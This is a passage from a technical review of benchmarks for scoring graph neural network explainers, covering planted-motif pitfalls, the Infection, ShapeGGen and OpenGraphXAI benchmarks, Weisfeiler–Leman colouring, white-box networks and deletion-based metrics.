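Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made an early attempt in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which they presented at the KDD conference in 2021. They list five pitfalls in scoring explainers against a planted motif:

1. **Bias term.** The network detects one class's motif and predicts the other class by default.
2. **Redundant evidence.** Part of the planted evidence is enough for the correct label.
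3. **Trivial explanation.** A procedure that ignores the network, such as PageRank, finds the mask.
4. **Weak network.** A network that predicts poorly may be using some other reason altogether.
5. **Misaligned architecture.** The network's design does not suit the task, so it may not process the evidence in the expected way.

GraphChef's default class on BA-2Motifs illustrates the bias term, and its rules for Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid illustrate redundant evidence. Agarwal and colleagues point out that randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover some masks, so these are even easier to find than PageRank's success suggests.

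The 2021 paper replaces the older benchmarks with three tasks called Infection, Community and negative evidence. In Infection, some nodes of a random graph are infected. The network predicts the length of the shortest path from an infected node to the target, and that path is the mask.

Suppose the nearest infected node is three edges from the target and only one path of that length connects them. Deleting any edge of the path changes the correct label, so a network that labels the graph correctly before and after each deletion must depend on all three edges. Edge counts, degrees and PageRank don't help, because they don't show which nodes are infected. If two paths are equally short, either one is enough to determine the label, so the evaluator has to leave such targets out.

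The label still depends on more than the path. The distance is exactly three only if every node within two edges of the target is healthy, so an accurate network has to take those nodes into account. However, an explainer that marks them loses points.

In the Community task, the network predicts which densely linked group a node belongs to. The evidence it uses can vary more here, because several of the node's neighbours usually belong to the same group and the network may not need them all.

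In the negative-evidence task, a network must decide whether a node has more neighbours of one colour, say red, than of another, blue. The code for the 2021 paper uses a one-layer network, so only direct neighbours can affect the answer. An ideal network could subtract the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones. For a node with three red neighbours and one blue, each red neighbour would then contribute +1 to the answer "red" and the blue one would contribute −1.

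Many explainers cannot show this. GNNExplainer's weights lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot give the blue neighbour a lower weight than it would give a neighbour with no effect. An explainer that reports the size of a gradient without its sign scores red and blue neighbours equally.

This experiment, named "saturation" in the code, presents a further difficulty. If a node has many more red neighbours than blue, adding or removing a red one barely changes the predicted probability. Each red neighbour therefore looks unimportant on its own, even though together they decide the answer.

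### GNNExplainer and gradients change places

On the older BA-Shapes benchmark, Ying and colleagues reported a score of 0.925 for GNNExplainer and 0.882 for gradients. On the newer Infection benchmark, GNNExplainer scored 0.32 and gradients scored 1.00. Someone choosing between the two explainers by their BA-Shapes scores would have picked the one that did far worse on Infection.

The obvious interpretation is that the BA-Shapes mask was wrong and the Infection mask is right. That may be part of the reason, but the two comparisons also differ in other ways:

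- **The networks.** Different teams trained them. By default, the 2021 code uses four GraphConv layers and passes the output of every layer to the final classifier.
- **The inputs.** In Infection, a node's features show whether it is infected. In BA-Shapes, all the information is in the edges.
- **The shape of the mask.** A house is a compact cluster around the target, while a path is thin and can end several edges away.
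- **The explainer's settings.** GNNExplainer has to run an optimisation for each prediction, and its results depend on how long it runs.

The last difference could matter a lot. *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025), a later benchmark, found that GNNExplainer improved with more optimisation steps, and ran it for 10,000. The score of 0.32 might therefore be low partly because the search stopped too early.

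The networks in the 2021 study may not all have been strong either, since *GraphFramEx* lists accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00 for that study. The reversal is good evidence that a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another. To attribute the reversal to the mask, researchers would have to change only the labelling rule and keep the graphs, architecture and explainer settings the same.

### ShapeGGen's motifs and masks

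Agarwal and colleagues built a generator called ShapeGGen to avoid three of the pitfalls: redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial explanations. It produces one large graph with labelled nodes, in four steps:

1. Start many small subgraphs, each from a copy of the motif.
2. Grow each subgraph by attaching new nodes, much as in a Barabási–Albert graph.
3. Join the subgraphs with extra edges, so that every node has between 1 and $K$ motifs in its neighbourhood.
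4. Label each node by how many motifs its direct neighbours belong to, minus one.

The standard version has 1,200 subgraphs of about 11 nodes each, with a house as the motif and $K=2$, so each node has one of two labels, depending on whether it is near one house or two. Each node has 11 features, of which four correlate with its label and seven are noise.

ShapeGGen provides separate masks for nodes, edges and features. The node mask marks every motif node within $L$ edges of the target, where $L$ is the number of layers in the network. If a graph has several valid explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compare the explainer's output with each of them and keep the best score. This handles redundant evidence only if the evaluator has listed every valid explanation.

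The design still leaves a network several ways to avoid the planted evidence, one of which is to use the informative features instead. A setting in ShapeGGen controls how well a classifier could do with those features alone. A network that relied on them would not need the houses, so the ground-truth node mask would be wrong even though the feature mask would be right.

Node degree may be another. A node near two houses is probably close to one of the edges that join subgraphs, which raise the degrees of the nodes they connect. Nobody seems to have measured how well degree predicts the label, although a decision tree would be enough to find out.

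The node mask also doesn't quite match the labelling rule. The label depends only on the target's direct neighbours, but the mask in the standard version extends three edges from the target. A house whose nearest node is three edges away is therefore in the mask, even though deleting it would not change the correct label. A perfect network could ignore that house, much as GraphChef ignores part of the mask on Tree-Cycles.

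As for weak networks, no generator can rule them out, because a network's strength depends on its training as well as on the data.

Agarwal and colleagues' faithfulness measure reruns the network on the explanation alone. They applied it to eight explainers and to random explanations, but not to the ground-truth masks. Testing the masks this way would have shown whether the evidence they mark was enough for the trained networks.

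Without that result, some of their findings are hard to interpret. When the motif was a house, the explanations had an average unfaithfulness of 0.75, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For triangles it was about 60% lower. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explainers fail on larger motifs, but the networks trained on houses may also have relied on something other than the motif. For node features, plain gradients were the most faithful, but they beat random explanations by only 0.001.

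### Weisfeiler–Leman colouring

In 2025, Fontanesi and colleagues created OpenGraphXAI, a collection of benchmarks based on real molecules. They searched the molecules for patterns that a GNN can learn, instead of planting a motif that a network might not learn.

The search uses Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) colouring, a procedure that gives each node a label, called a colour, based on its surroundings. In a molecule, an atom's first colour is its element. In every round, each node collects its neighbours' colours from the previous round, and each distinct collection becomes a new colour:

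$$c_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Hash}\big(\{\!\{\, c_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \,\}\!\}\big)$$

The double braces mean that repeated colours count separately, and the hash gives each collection its own name.

The two four-node graphs from the beginning show how this works. One is a triangle a, b, c with a fourth node d attached to c, and the other is a ring. All nodes start with the same colour, so the first round depends only on the number of neighbours:

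| Node | Colour after round 1 | Neighbours' colours, which give the colour after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2, 3 |
| b | 2 | 2, 3 |
| c | 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| d | 1 | 3 |
| Every ring node | 2 | 2, 2 |

Node a has the same colour as the ring nodes after one round but a different colour after two, because one of its neighbours has three neighbours.

Message passing also updates a node from its neighbours, so the colours limit what a GNN can distinguish. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour after $\ell$ rounds, no ordinary message-passing network with $\ell$ layers can distinguish them. A GNN with enough layers can therefore learn to recognise a pattern that corresponds to a colour.

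### From a colour to a benchmark

To turn a dataset with two classes into a benchmark, Fontanesi and colleagues count the graphs of each class in which each colour occurs and take the colours with the largest differences between the classes. For a chosen colour, they then keep only the graphs of one class that contain it and the graphs of the other that don't. The mask marks each node with that colour and everything within $\ell$ edges of it, where $\ell$ is the number of rounds that produced the colour.

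The collection has 15 datasets, each with 901 to 5,872 molecules. In five of them, each class has its own motif. In the other ten, only one class has a motif, and explainers are scored only on that class, so no ground-truth mask is needed for the default class. Fontanesi and colleagues also provide a way to generate more than 2,000 further benchmarks.

They trained a GIN on each dataset to a validation F1 score of at least 0.92 and compared four explainers with a random baseline. CAM came first on 13 of the 15 datasets. It was significantly better than the others in a statistical test, while integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and plain gradients were not significantly better than random scores. It took at least seven datasets for the differences among the methods to be significant at the 1% level, which is a good argument against ranking explainers on two or three benchmarks.

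Some of the scores are far below chance. On the november dataset, plain gradients had an AUROC of 0.018, so they ranked the motif atoms below almost all the others. CAM scored 1.000 on the same network. This may be because gradients tend to favour well-connected nodes, and a motif at the end of a chain contains atoms with few neighbours. Fontanesi and colleagues give an example from another molecule, in which the motif is three carbon atoms at the end of a chain.

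### A one-layer network that cannot see the motif

OpenGraphXAI guarantees that a GNN can learn the masked pattern, but not that the trained network uses it. Several colours may separate the same two classes, and the designers choose only one per class for the masks.

This happens even with the four-node graphs. Suppose every graph in class 1 is a triangle with the extra node, and every graph in class 0 is a ring. After one round, the colours of c and d each occur only in class 1. Choosing d's colour gives a mask with c and d, while choosing c's colour gives a mask with all four nodes. Both masks satisfy the method's conditions, but a network may use only one of the colours.

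The dataset charlie, which has 1,006 molecules and a motif for each class, is a clear case in the published results. The class 0 motif takes zero rounds of colouring, so it is an atom of a certain element, and the class 1 motif takes three rounds. Yet the network Fontanesi and colleagues selected for charlie has one layer, and its F1 score is 1.000 on the training, validation and test sets.

A one-layer network cannot recognise a three-round colour. It can respond at most to small pieces of the class 1 motif, not to their full arrangement. The simplest rule that explains its perfect score is to predict class 0 if the atom is present and class 1 otherwise.

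The explainers' scores fit this rule. Integrated gradients scored 1.000 for class 0 and 0.406 for class 1, where the random baseline scored 0.489. CAM scored 0.883 for class 0 and 0.599 for class 1. CAM may have lost points in class 0 because it scores nodes after message passing, when the atom's neighbours also carry its signal.

Averaging the two classes equally gives CAM a score of 0.741 and integrated gradients 0.703, which puts CAM ahead even though integrated gradients always ranked the atoms in the class 0 mask first. If the network predicts class 1 by default, the class 1 mask is wrong and only the class 0 scores are meaningful.

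The other datasets with two motifs are harder to interpret, because their networks have enough layers to recognise both. These are CAM's scores on all five:

| Dataset | Rounds for the class 0 motif | Rounds for the class 1 motif | Network layers | CAM, class 0 | CAM, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.942 | 0.642 |
| bravo | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.697 | 0.988 |
| charlie | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.599 |
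| delta | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| echo | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.856 | 0.706 |

Only delta has nearly equal scores for the two classes. In alfa, bravo and charlie, one class scores about 0.3 higher than the other, which is a reason to test these networks for a default class. A first test could be to delete one class's motif from a molecule. If the prediction never changes, the network is probably not using that motif.

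### Molecule size as a partial clue

The filtering step may also link class to molecule size, because a larger molecule has more atoms and so more chances to contain the chosen colour.

Suppose that each atom has a 2% chance of having the colour, independently of the others. A molecule of 15 atoms then contains the colour with probability $1-0.98^{15}$, or 26%, and one of 45 atoms with probability 60%. If both original classes have equal numbers of the two sizes, then after filtering, large molecules make up 70% of the class with the motif and 35% of the class without it. If the two classes are equally common, guessing the class from size alone would be right about 67% of the time.

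Molecule size is far from a perfect shortcut to the class, but a network could combine it with other clues. Fontanesi and colleagues recommend splits in which the training, validation and test sets have similar mixtures of classes and sizes. Such splits make the sets comparable, but they also carry any link between size and class into the test set. That link should be weaker when each class needs its own motif, because filtering then favours large molecules in both classes.

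Fontanesi and colleagues could check for many of these alternatives with little extra computation, because their method already computes the colours of every molecule. For each finished benchmark, they could list any other colour that separates the classes, along with the accuracy of simple classifiers based on size or the number of atoms of each element. Finding no such alternative would rule out the easiest shortcuts, but it wouldn't prove what a network uses, since a network can combine many weak clues.

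### Networks with a known rule

White-box benchmarks fix the network's rule in advance, so researchers don't have to work out what rule training produced. Monti et al. did this for feature explanations, and Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson extended it to edges. Their network imitates label propagation, in which a node adopts the label most of its neighbours have.

With two labels and one layer, the probability of label 1 is

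$$p = \sigma(n_1 - n_0)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of neighbours with each label, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero.

Nerini and colleagues call a set of edges an important subgraph if removing all of it lowers the probability of the predicted label to 0.5 or less, but removing only part of it doesn't. The ground truth is the union of all such sets. If a node has three neighbours with label 1 and one with label 0, removing any two of the three supporting edges produces a tie. Removing just one doesn't change the prediction, but all three belong to the ground truth because each is in at least one of these pairs. This handles redundant evidence, because the rule shows that the network uses all three edges.

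They also require every important edge to have a larger absolute score than every unimportant one. This requirement is too strict for negative evidence. In the example, an exact explanation of $n_1 - n_0$ gives each supporting edge +1 and the opposing edge −1. All four absolute scores are equal, so the exact explanation fails the requirement. Knowing the rule removes the doubt about what the network does, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as important.

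The researchers tested five explainers on random graphs of 1,000 nodes and on three citation networks, using two-layer versions of the rule. None of the explainers always found the most relevant edges. A common error was to mark an edge leading into a neighbour whose message did not support the prediction. The researchers corrected this afterwards by treating all edges that feed into an unimportant edge as unimportant too.

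The other error was numerical. If 20 more neighbours have label 1 than label 0, the probability is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. Dividing the weights by 10 changes the probability to 0.88 and restores a usable gradient without changing the predicted label. Nerini and colleagues found that rescaling the weights this way made some explainers more reliable.

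*WOMBAT* (2026) applies white-box testing to networks for molecules. Its results for nine networks, under two settings labelled $r_1$ and $r_2$, include the following ranges:

| Explainer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.942–1.000 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.942–1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| SubgraphX | 0.798–0.960 | 0.793–0.957 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If every atom had the same score, the AUROC would be exactly 0.500, as it was on all nine networks. Saturation could cause this for plain gradients, since a flat output has a gradient of zero for every atom. Integrated gradients would be less affected because it follows the output from a blank input. A ranking of explainers can therefore change with the setting even when the evaluator knows the rule.

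### Scores that need no mask

Most people who use explainers have a trained network but no ground-truth mask. The 2026 framework by Nerini and colleagues is meant for them. It measures pertinence by deleting edges. It also measures whether repeated runs agree, how long the explainer takes, and how many changes, made in the explanation's order, are needed to alter the prediction. This last measure, called effective compactness, stops at 100 changes.

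These are some of the average results for node classification on three datasets, one of which is BA-Shapes:

| Explainer | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features | Edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

Plain gradients ranked edges better than GNNExplainer, as they did on Infection, but GNNExplainer ranked features much better. The disagreement between BA-Shapes and Infection may therefore depend partly on which kind of evidence the explainers had to rank.

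The last column shows how far deletion can take a graph from the training data. Even with integrated gradients, the evaluator deleted an average of 37 edges. Nerini and colleagues replace feature values with those of a typical node from another class, so each value is realistic, but the combination may not be.

Another way to avoid deletion, described in *BAGEL*, is to keep the explanation fixed and randomise the features of everything else. This wouldn't work on BA-2Motifs because all its nodes have the same features, so drawing replacements from the dataset would change nothing and every explanation would pass.

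*GInX-Eval* (2023) fine-tunes the network on the reduced graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the deleted edges were important, the network should do worse even after fine-tuning. The paper also tests the ground-truth mask as an explanation, alongside random scores and an inverted mask that ranks the motif edges last. This is a sensible use of a planted motif, because it tests the mask instead of assuming it is correct.

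However, fine-tuning can also teach the network a new rule. Suppose a network recognises houses on BA-2Motifs, and an explainer correctly ranks the motif edges first. Deleting the top five edges from every graph destroys the cycle and most of the house, but it leaves 21 edges in each house graph and 20 in each cycle graph. During fine-tuning, the network can recover its perfect accuracy by learning to count edges. The test would then rate the deleted edges as unimportant, although the original network relied on them.
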